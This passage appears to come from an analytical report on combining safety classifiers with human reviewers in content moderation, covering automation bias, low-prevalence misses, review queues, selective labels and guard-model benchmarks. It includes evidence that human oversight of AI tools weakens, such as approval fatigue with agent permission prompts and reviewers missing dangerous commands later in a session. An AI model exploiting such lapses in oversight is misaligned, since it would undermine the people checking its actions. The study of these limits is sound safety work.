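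Explaining an AI system's recommendations can make people more likely to accept wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), 1,626 people judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer, and some participants also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Participants' accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, so explanations gave no significant improvement over showing only the AI's confidence.

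The researchers also tried explaining a second possible answer when the AI was unsure, hoping people would then trust the AI less. This did not significantly improve final decisions either.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also give a reliable classifier too little weight. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020), participants decided whether a signal was present, with and without an automated aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and a level of certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, meaning that the average evidence for items with and without a signal differed by 3 standard deviations. In the standard model, an unbiased detector with a d′ of 3 is right about 93% of the time.

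McCarley compared the results with several models of how a person might combine the aid's advice with their own evidence. The participants did about as badly as the least efficient models predicted, and they used the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's judgements. He concluded that the participants largely disregarded the aid.

The most detailed evidence comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They saw the image alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The reference label combined the opinions of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

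The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. This improved their accuracy when the AI was highly confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray.

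The second error is easiest to see with odds. Suppose the probability of a disease is 50% before anyone looks at the image, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 80% after looking, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI had picked up exactly the same features as the radiologist, its prediction would add nothing, and the probability would still be 80%. A moderator who reads an insult and then sees a high toxicity score could make the same mistake by treating the score as independent evidence, when it may reflect the same words the moderator just read.

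In the paper's model, seeing the AI's predictions still helps people who only underweight them, though less than it could, but it can make people who count the same evidence twice less accurate. Given these errors, the researchers calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI assistance or to the AI alone.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect. It reanalyzed the radiology data and found suggestive evidence of other patterns from its own experiment.

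Neglect may fade with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some continued to reject about half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all.

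More agreement does not necessarily mean better decisions. The radiologists could have learned when the AI was right, or they could have stopped checking it. Patient mortality did not change, but that is too broad a measure to distinguish between these explanations.

Both problems can occur in the same workplace. OpenAI uses a model to review every proposed code change in its internal repositories. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled several times when she thought one of the model's comments was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. She also said that people were starting to treat the model's approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy.

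### Missing harmful items because they are rare

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated airport baggage in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among those who show the effect.

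Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches with targets in 40–60% of trials and searches with targets in 1–30%. Setting A's queue, at 60% harmful, would fall in the first group, and setting B's, at 18%, in the second. The paper cites earlier experiments in which lowering the prevalence alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. If B's reviewers were affected that much, they would confirm only 60–70% of the harmful items, and B would lose most or all of its advantage.

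B's queue might cause a smaller drop than that, because many of the worst results come from searches for rarer targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, for example, reports miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most 10% of trials contain a target.

Caruso and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found little change in sensitivity. The main change is in the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. People who need more evidence miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

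This makes B more robust than the 68% limit suggests. In the standard model of signal detection, B's reviewers have a d′ of about 3.3. If greater caution lowers their detection rate from 90% to 68%, it also lowers their rate of wrongful removals from 2% to about 0.2%. B then leaves about 40 errors, still fewer than A's 46.8. B loses its advantage only if detection falls below about 60%.

Moderators might shift in the opposite direction. When people classify items one at a time without learning whether they were right, they may broaden a category as its members become rarer. For example, someone who sees fewer threatening faces may start to count more neutral ones as threatening. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people broadened the category when they got no feedback and missed more of the rare items, as usual, when they did. In searches for road hazards and abnormal blood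 cells, withholding feedback removed the tendency to miss rare targets but did not reliably reverse it.

Judging posts against a hate-speech policy is more like classifying items than like searching a suitcase, and moderators may get little immediate feedback. A queue full of harmless posts could therefore lead them to remove too many posts. If B's reviewers become readier to remove posts but are no worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, B loses its advantage once they wrongly remove more than about 8.4% of the harmless ones. None of these experiments tested moderators, so the direction of the shift in a real queue is unknown.

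Reviewers can also catch less as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Rarity, boredom and habit could all have contributed. If reviewers in the 10,000-item example confirmed only 13.6% of harmful items in both settings, setting A would leave about 93 errors and setting B about 96, so B's additional reviews would make the pipeline slightly worse.

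Anthropic also found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, frequent permission requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

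The advertising study had a similar result for one reviewer. With the findings hidden, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With the findings on screen, the reviewer's rates for the same three groups were 61%, 50% and 59%. The findings may have kept the reviewer alert, or the reviewer may have tended to agree with them.

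Researchers have had little success in reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of several changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting short periods with many targets, and giving feedback during them, increased detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. A moderation service could copy this by occasionally giving reviewers a batch of known violations, but the batches would take review time.

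### When people improve on the classifier

Whether a human reviewer is worth having depends on what you compare the human and AI together with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

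The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

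Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. This could explain both rows, but the experiment did not test it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The authors checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

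These averages are better evidence about showing people advice than about dividing items between people and a classifier. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the comparison was exploratory and other differences between the experiments could explain the association.

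People can also add value when neither side is clearly better. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with reviews and logic questions, choosing items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In every version, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. They point out that earlier studies of explanations had usually used an AI that was much more accurate than people. Such an AI leaves few mistakes for people to correct. In one of these studies, people detected 51.1% of deceptive reviews correctly, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

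Routing can pick out the items on which people are more accurate than the AI, even if the AI is better overall. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI system rated 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's AI model, with 87.7% accuracy. Majority votes of human raters were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

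The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it was among the best on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. They also had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, while a moderation team may have time for only one per post.

People contribute most clearly when they know something the classifier doesn't. Clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but AI predictions did not. In moderation, local knowledge or a user's earlier conversations could help reviewers in the same way. This advantage may shrink if an operator also gives the classifier all of that information.

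*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, gives a more favourable picture than the averages above, since most of the studies reported benefits from combining people and AI. But the studies defined effectiveness in different ways and usually measured short-term performance on a task, so a reported benefit may only mean that doctors did better with AI than without it.

### What reviewers see before they decide

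An operator can show reviewers a classifier's evidence without its verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences for which the AI had low confidence. They divided raters into ten groups, one without assistance and nine that saw different parts of the AI's output. Those parts included search results, selected quotations from websites, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw two opposing arguments.

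Accuracy improved significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%, only when raters saw both search results and quotations. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly reduced it when the verdict was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The opposing arguments made no clear difference in either case, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored them.

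In a later round, raters with search results and quotations reviewed the AI's low-confidence sentences, and the whole pipeline reached 91.3% accuracy, two percentage points higher than with the unassisted raters in the first round. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because earlier participants could take part again. The comparison between groups that worked at the same time is better evidence that the quotations helped.

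Reviewers can also decide before they see the classifier's output. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. One version of the radiology experiment also collected each radiologist's assessment without AI before showing the predictions. The researchers found no sign that the order affected accuracy, so making a first judgement may not be enough to help people combine it correctly with the AI's prediction.

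A blind first decision also shows how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the classifier's output and whether the changes are right, but it takes more time. If the queue contains only flagged posts, reviewers know that the classifier rated each one as likely to be harmful, even when the score is hidden. Mixing in some unflagged posts would weaken this clue, but would also make harmful posts a smaller share of the queue.

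Telling reviewers whether their decisions were right might teach them when to trust the classifier. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Experiments that gave participants this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations were associated with a gain over the better of people alone and AI alone when participants received feedback, and with a loss when they did not. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the authors call for direct tests. To give feedback, a moderation service would need to know the correct decision soon after the review, and feedback could make reviewers miss rare violations more often.

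The best display may change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised raters, unassisted accuracy on all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. Sending those sentences to unassisted people still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

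## Review capacity, delay and missing labels

A flagged item goes into the review queue, but the classifier's decision stands until a reviewer gets to it. The examples so far left out that wait and included the correct label for every item, even those nobody reviewed. An operator with limited review capacity has to deal with both the delay and the missing labels.

### From flag to review

Suppose a classifier flags 120 posts an hour and reviewers can check 100. The queue grows by 20 posts an hour, so after eight hours 160 are waiting. If reviewers take posts in order, a post flagged then waits 1.6 hours. During that wait, a harmful post does damage if the platform leaves flagged posts up, and a harmless post stays blocked if the platform hides them.

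The queue shrinks only when reviewers can check posts faster than they are flagged. If flags fall to 80 an hour overnight and staffing stays the same, clearing the backlog takes another eight hours. If flags continue at 120 an hour around the clock, 2,400 posts are waiting after five days, and a newly flagged post waits a day for review.

The formula for pipeline error leaves out the loss from the classifier's decision while an item waits for review. When that loss is included, a classifier with higher recall can lead to higher pipeline error. In the next example, 100 harmful posts arrive every hour, and each gets its views evenly over its first four hours. Flagged posts stay up until someone reviews them, and reviewers check 100 posts an hour without making mistakes.

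| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged per hour | 70 | 83 |
| Harmless posts flagged per hour | 25 | 37 |
| Harmful posts missed per hour | 30 | 17 |
| **Standalone errors per hour** | **55** | **54** |
| Hours of visibility, missed posts | 960 | 544 |
| Hours of visibility, posts in the queue | 0 | 531 |
| **Total hours of visibility** | **960** | **1,075** |

The last three rows cover harmful posts that arrive over eight hours. B has higher recall and slightly fewer standalone errors than A, but its 120 flags an hour exceed review capacity, so flagged posts wait an average of 0.8 hours. The delay to the 83 harmful posts B catches each hour outweighs the benefit of catching 13 more than A. If posts drew their views over more than about 5.1 hours, B would do better than A, because a missed post would then do more damage relative to a delayed one.

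The operator could also keep B and raise its threshold until it flags 100 posts an hour. B would then cause less harm than A if more than 70 of those 100 were harmful. At the lower threshold, 69% of the posts B flags are harmful, so the 100 highest-scoring posts would need only a slightly higher share. The problem is therefore queueing everything B flags at the lower threshold.

### Deciding what enters the queue

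Lykouris and Weng divide the platform's task into three decisions. When a post arrives, the platform keeps or removes it (classification) and decides whether to put it in the review queue (admission). When a reviewer is free, the platform chooses a waiting post (scheduling).

In their model, the classifier sees only a post's type, which stands for all the features it can detect. Posts of the same type still differ in their cost per period, c, which is positive for harmful posts and negative for harmless ones. Only a reviewer can observe c. Without a review, the platform should remove a type of post if its average cost is positive and keep it otherwise. The expected loss per period is then

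r = min(E[max(c, 0)], E[max(−c, 0)])

The first term is the harm from keeping the post, and the second is the value lost by removing it. If half the posts of a type have a cost of +1 and the other half −1, r is 0.5. If 95% have a cost of +1 and the rest −1, the platform should remove them all, and r is 0.05.

A post has a lifetime of ℓ periods during which people would view it. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is rℓ, which the paper calls idiosyncrasy loss because it comes from differences between posts that the classifier cannot distinguish. If a reviewer decides after D periods, the expected loss is the delay loss, which is rD, or rℓ if D exceeds ℓ. Admitting more posts to review reduces idiosyncrasy loss but increases delay loss.

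Their admission rule, named BACID, compares the two. It admits a post if

βrℓ ≥ Q

Here Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, used to estimate the delay that one more post would cause. The factor β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. With two types that both have a lifetime of 200 periods, β is 1/20. The rule then admits a post with r = 0.5 if no more than five of its type are waiting, and a post with r = 0.05 only if none are. To schedule reviews, the platform picks the type with the most waiting posts, after adjusting for how quickly people can review that type, and takes its oldest post.

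One weakness of fixed thresholds on the expected cost, by comparison, is that the expected cost does not measure how much a review could help. Suppose posts of one type have a cost of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Their average cost is 0, and r, the expected loss a review prevents, is 0.05. In another type, 90% of posts have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +5. Their average cost is −0.4, which looks less borderline, but r is 0.5, ten times as high.

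Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to changes in post volume and staffing. Even a threshold that suits the average hour can send reviewers too many posts during a busy period and, on the same day, too few during a quiet one, leaving them idle while the classifier makes mistakes they had time to correct.

Lykouris and Weng measure a rule by its regret, the extra loss per period compared with a benchmark that has the same limited capacity but reviews its chosen posts with little or no delay. In one of their examples, a post arrives every period and the only reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods, so the benchmark reviews half of the posts. Reviewing nothing has a regret of rℓ/2. Queueing everything has a regret of at least rℓ/6, because the backlog grows until posts reach the end of their lifetime before the reviewer gets to them. Under both policies, regret grows in proportion to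 the posts' lifetime.

The limit on BACID's regret grows only with the square root of the lifetime, so a hundredfold longer lifetime would raise it about tenfold. The paper also proves that in some settings no deterministic rule that stays the same over time can avoid square-root growth. The limit also rises with the number of types and with how far the benchmark may shift review capacity between periods. These results describe how losses grow in difficult cases and do not predict the loss on a particular platform.

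The simulation ran for 500,000 periods, with a new post in 60% of them. About 16% of posts of the first type were harmful, and about 54% of the second. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two reviewers for 1,000. Nine reviewers could finish 0.45 reviews per period and two could finish 0.10, which on average was enough to review about 63% of all posts.

BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, and their regret generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the values. The paper's settings show why a fixed rule fails. For example, admitting every post of the second type adds about 300 posts to the queue during each understaffed stretch, and the next well-staffed stretch clears only about 200.

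Another of the five rules used the current arrival rates and staffing to set how many posts it admitted for review, but it still did much worse than BACID. More posts arrived than people could review, so the rule admitted as many as reviewers could finish on average. This left no spare capacity to clear a backlog that built up by chance.

None of the five alternatives took the queue length into account, so the simulation does not show that an operator needs BACID. A simpler rule, such as raising the threshold whenever the queue passes a certain length, might provide much of the benefit. The model also assumes that the platform knows each post's lifetime and that a post does the same harm in every period. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) extends the problem of congested experts to language models.

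### How far Twitter's moderators could get

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue with real posts from their one-day sample of Twitter. The number of tweets that people can review in a day follows from four quantities:

reviewed tweets = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

In the main simulation, each moderator checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators check each tweet, so each additional moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day. Based on the paper's estimates of tweet volume, 1,000 moderators could review about a fifth of the original German tweets posted in a day, but only about 0.5% of the English ones.

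The simulation ranks tweets for human review by multiplying the classifier's hatefulness score by log(1 + engagement), where engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. A tweet with a score of 0.3 and 20 interactions gets 0.91 and ranks above one with a score of 0.9 and a single interaction, which gets 0.62. A tweet with no interactions gets zero, however hateful it is, and this happened to 67% of hateful tweets. The researchers reason that such tweets cause essentially no exposure, but people can see a tweet without interacting with it, and a threat aimed at one person can do harm even if it gets no likes or replies.

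The staffing estimate used the moderator numbers that Twitter reported in autumn 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. With that staffing, moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The reductions were substantial for English, French and German, but close to zero for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Coverage, the share of hateful tweets that reach a reviewer, ranged from about 1% for Spanish to 25% for German. Twitter probably had more moderators in September 2022, when people posted the tweets, because it had not yet cut staff, so these figures may understate what it could have done then.

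The researchers also calculated what it would cost to do much better. Percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| | Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | Review 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| German | $20.7 million | $13.6 million |
| All eight languages | 7.9% | 16.6% |

For English, the first figure pays for roughly 1,100 moderators, who would review about 0.6% of the day's tweets. Reviewing so few can have a large effect because a small number of tweets attract most of the attention. Across all eight languages, 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement with hate. The paper concludes that reducing exposure is much cheaper than reviewing most hateful tweets, but German is an exception in its results. That exception may be due to chance, because the two columns come from different samples and the 95% confidence interval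 for the German engagement figure runs from $8 million to $30 million.

Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms can afford this much human review, because the costs for English and German are far below the maximum fines under British and German law. Their estimates cover only wages, not management, training or infrastructure, but they also assume three reviewers per tweet, which is probably more than platforms use. With one reviewer per tweet and 200 tweets an hour, the cost of preventing 80% of engagement in all eight languages falls from 7.9% of revenue to 1.3%.

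That saving depends on the simulation's most important assumption, that moderators deal with every hateful tweet they review before it gets any further exposure. In the simulation, a single reviewer working twice as fast is therefore as accurate as three slower ones. If reviewers caught only 90% of the hateful tweets they reviewed, and a third of the exposure came before their decision, the average reduction under reported staffing would fall from 24.5% to about 15%. The simulation also leaves out wrongful removals. If reviewers checked 300,000 English tweets a day and removed 2% of the harmless ones, as in the 10,000-item example, they would wrongly remove almost 6,000 tweets a day.

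The simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented. A real platform could not prevent engagement it had already measured, so it would have to predict which tweets would spread later. The exposure estimates are therefore better evidence of how limited the staffing was than of how much harm a given number of moderators would prevent.

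### Labels for reviewed items only

Limited capacity also affects what an operator can learn about the classifier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, and the classifier flags 50 of them along with 50 harmless ones. Reviewers check all 100 flagged items and nothing else. The operator then uses their decisions to measure recall:

| | Reviewed items | All items |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 100 |
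| Harmful and flagged | 50 | 50 |
| **Recall** | **100%** | **50%** |

The records contain only items the classifier flagged, so measured recall would be 100% for any classifier that caught at least one harmful item. The other 50 harmful items never enter the test data.

The same records can make a better classifier look worse. Suppose a new classifier catches 45 of the 50 harmful items that reviewers found and 40 of the 50 that they never saw. Its true recall is 85%. On the old records, which count only the harmful items reviewers found, it scores 90%, while the classifier it would replace scores 100%.

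Other fields have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. It also notes that medical researchers had long known the problem as verification bias, because estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients.

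Missing labels can harm training as well as testing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a child-maltreatment hotline where outcomes were known only for calls that staff chose to investigate. Every method that used these outcomes did worse on the full set of calls than it had with complete labels. The drop was especially large for the learning-to-defer method of Madras and colleagues.

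In a moderation pipeline, the classifier helps to select its future training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this loop with a system that gets the true label only if an item's score reaches a threshold. The obvious approach, which the paper calls naive, is to retrain on those items alone. A classifier that scores coded abuse below the threshold would then get no reviewed examples from which to learn to raise those scores.

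Lykouris and Weng show that this can go badly wrong even if the system tries to allow for its uncertainty. They simulated a version of BACID that does not know the values of r and uses optimistic estimates, which are high for types with few labels. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful, but texts had ten times the lifetime. Texts filled the queue before the first video arrived. The queue of texts then stayed longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers always took a text next. They reviewed no videos in 100,000 periods. With no labels for videos, the system estimated their average cost at zero and kept all of them, about 38,000 by the simulation's arrival rates.

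The rule made this mistake because its estimate of a review's value was based only on correcting the post under review. It ignored how a video's label could improve the classifier's decisions on later videos. The damage was greatest at intermediate lifetimes. When videos had very short lifetimes, leaving them up did little harm, and when their lifetimes were close to those of texts, some videos did get reviews.

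### Ways to get the missing labels

Statistical corrections cannot fully replace the missing reviews. A common approach gives more weight to reviewed items that resemble unreviewed ones. But in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data contain everything that influenced the selection. Their alternative uses cases on which experts consistently agree, but it would help little with posts that no expert has seen.

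*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two conditions to determine an algorithm's performance when only items selected for review have labels. Among items with the same recorded features, selection must not depend on the true label, and every kind of item must have some chance of selection. A fixed threshold meets the first condition because review depends only on the score, but it violates the second because items below the threshold are never reviewed. User reports give those items a chance of review, but people report posts partly because they are harmful, which violates the first condition.

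With random admission, the operator sends people a small random share of the posts that the classifier would let through. Their labels provide training examples and can also be used to estimate how many harmful posts the classifier misses. This lengthens the queue. Suppose the reviewers who receive 120 flags an hour spend five of their 100 hourly reviews on random posts. After eight hours, 200 flagged posts are waiting instead of 160, and the wait for a new one is 2.1 hours instead of 1.6. The operator also has 40 labels for unflagged posts. If 0.5% of unflagged posts are harmful, as in the recall example, reviewers will find one missed post about every five days.

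Label-driven admission uses fewer reviews by concentrating on types of post for which the classifier has little data. In Lykouris and Weng's version, a post qualifies if the labels so far leave real doubt about whether the platform should keep or remove posts of that type. Qualifying posts go to a separate queue, which reviewers serve first. This queue holds only one post at a time, so it cannot take up all review capacity while other posts wait. In the simulation with texts and videos, this was enough to reveal early on that videos were usually harmful. With the paper's settings, the rule stops sending videos to this queue after roughly 100 have been reviewed.

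This saves a great deal of reviewer time compared with random admission, but once the system is confident that a type is harmless on average, it stops requesting labels for that type. If 5% of those posts are harmful, the classifier will keep letting the harmful ones through, and label-driven admission will not reveal how many there are. The method also depends on how posts are divided into types. If the classifier's features do not separate coded abuse from ordinary conversation, the many labels for ordinary conversation will make the system confident that both are harmless.

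Lykouris and Weng also consider setting aside a fixed share of the workforce for labelling, but object that this wastes capacity because a fixed share cannot adapt to changing arrivals. An operator could instead schedule random reviews for quiet hours, when they delay few other decisions. The sample would still have to include posts from busy hours, because people may post different things at night than during the day.

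## How safety classifiers are benchmarked now

Every item in a benchmark has a label, so researchers can measure recall as well as precision without the problem of selective labels. But most benchmarks score only the classifier's decisions, and they contain a much larger share of harmful items than a working service receives.

### From collected items to a score

Researchers first collect items, often by combining public datasets. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tests a guard model on ten public sets of prompts, some written to probe particular weaknesses. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new processor, also tests the developer's guard models on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages.

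The next step is to make sure the test has enough harmful items. To measure a recall of about 90% to within three percentage points, researchers need about 380 of them. If 1% of posts are harmful, they would have to label about 38,000 random posts to find that many, but a test set that is half harmful needs only about 770 items.

Each item then needs a reference label from an expert, a crowdworker or another model. Some items fall between safe and unsafe, and how researchers count them changes the score. *Exstill* counts items labelled "controversial" as unsafe in one calculation and as safe in another, then reports the better result for each benchmark. An operator has to choose one interpretation in advance, so these scores are somewhat higher than an operator should expect.

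Finally, the researchers run the classifier and compare its output with the labels. *YuFeng-XGuard* uses a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses on every dataset. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*TRACE* (2026) reports F1, false positive rates and false negative rates for prompts, a model's written reasoning and its final answers. It also measures whether a guard model identifies the right evidence for its decision. Such evidence might help reviewers, as quotations helped the fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues, but *TRACE* does not measure its effect on anyone's decisions. All three evaluations score the guard model's output directly, with no reviewer in between.

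Some benchmarks report AUC, or the recall at a fixed false-positive rate such as 5%. AUC covers all thresholds, including many that would flag more items than people could review. A fixed rate is more useful if it suits the operator's review capacity. In the 10,000-item example, the higher threshold (setting A) sent 100 items to reviewers and had a false-positive rate of 0.4%. At 5%, the false alarms alone would number 495.

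### Adjusting for the base rate

The effect of the base rate on precision follows from a short formula. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the results per 10,000 items are:

| Share of items that are harmful | True positives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
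|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 2.7% | 243 | 487 | 33% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |

Almost every flag is right on the test set, where half the items are harmful. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would clear more than five harmless flagged items for each harmful one. To keep 95% precision at that base rate, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of its current rate.

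Even the ranking of two classifiers can depend on the base rate. Suppose one guard model flags 95% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, while another flags 80% and 1%. As in the earlier example, reviewers check every flagged item, confirming 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly removing 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Sensitive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| F1 when 50% of items are harmful | 0.95 | 0.88 |
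| F1 when 1% of items are harmful | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Reviews per 10,000 items at 1% | 590 | 179 |
| Pipeline errors per 10,000 items at 1% | 24.4 | 30.0 |

The sensitive model scores better on the half-harmful test set, and the cautious one scores better at the realistic base rate. But if reviewer effort is ignored, the sensitive model makes the better pipeline, like the lower threshold in the earlier example. Its 411 additional reviews prevent 5.6 errors, so the cautious model is better if each review counts as more than about 0.014 errors. Correcting a benchmark for the base rate therefore gives a more realistic standalone result, but it doesn't measure the pipeline error.

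Small test sets also make it hard to estimate a low false-positive rate. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a recall of 98.5% on 397 violations and a false-positive rate of 0.42% on 238 harmless items, which means its guard model wrongly flagged one harmless item. With so few harmless items, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%. The model's precision was 99.7% in the test, but at a base rate of 1% it could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. This evaluation also scores the model without reviewers.

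The base rate also affects calibration. Suppose half the items in a test set are harmful, and 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. If 1% of a service's items are harmful, and harmful and harmless items otherwise score as they did in the test, only about 4% of the items that score 0.8 will be harmful. *UniGuard* (2026) reports calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as well as F1. Its guard model's calibration error was on average 35 percentage points lower than that of another small guard model. This measure is useful to an operator who routes items by score, but *UniGuard* does not evaluate reviewers' decisions.

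### Random posts and difficult posts on Bluesky

A recent benchmark makes it possible to compare results on ordinary and enriched samples. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025 and selected 4,000 of them for a benchmark called ModerationBench. It has four groups of 1,000 posts:

- Random posts come from the full stream.
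- Moderated posts already had a label from Bluesky's moderation service, with equal numbers for each of its nine main labels.
- Near-moderated posts had no such label but were the most similar in meaning to the moderated ones.
- Safe posts came from verified organisations such as news media and universities.

Two of the researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the moderated posts, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones and none of the safe ones. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5, the best model on random posts, when given Bluesky's full policy. The last column follows from the other figures.

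| Posts | Unsafe | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | about 1.5% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | about 12% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | about 68% |

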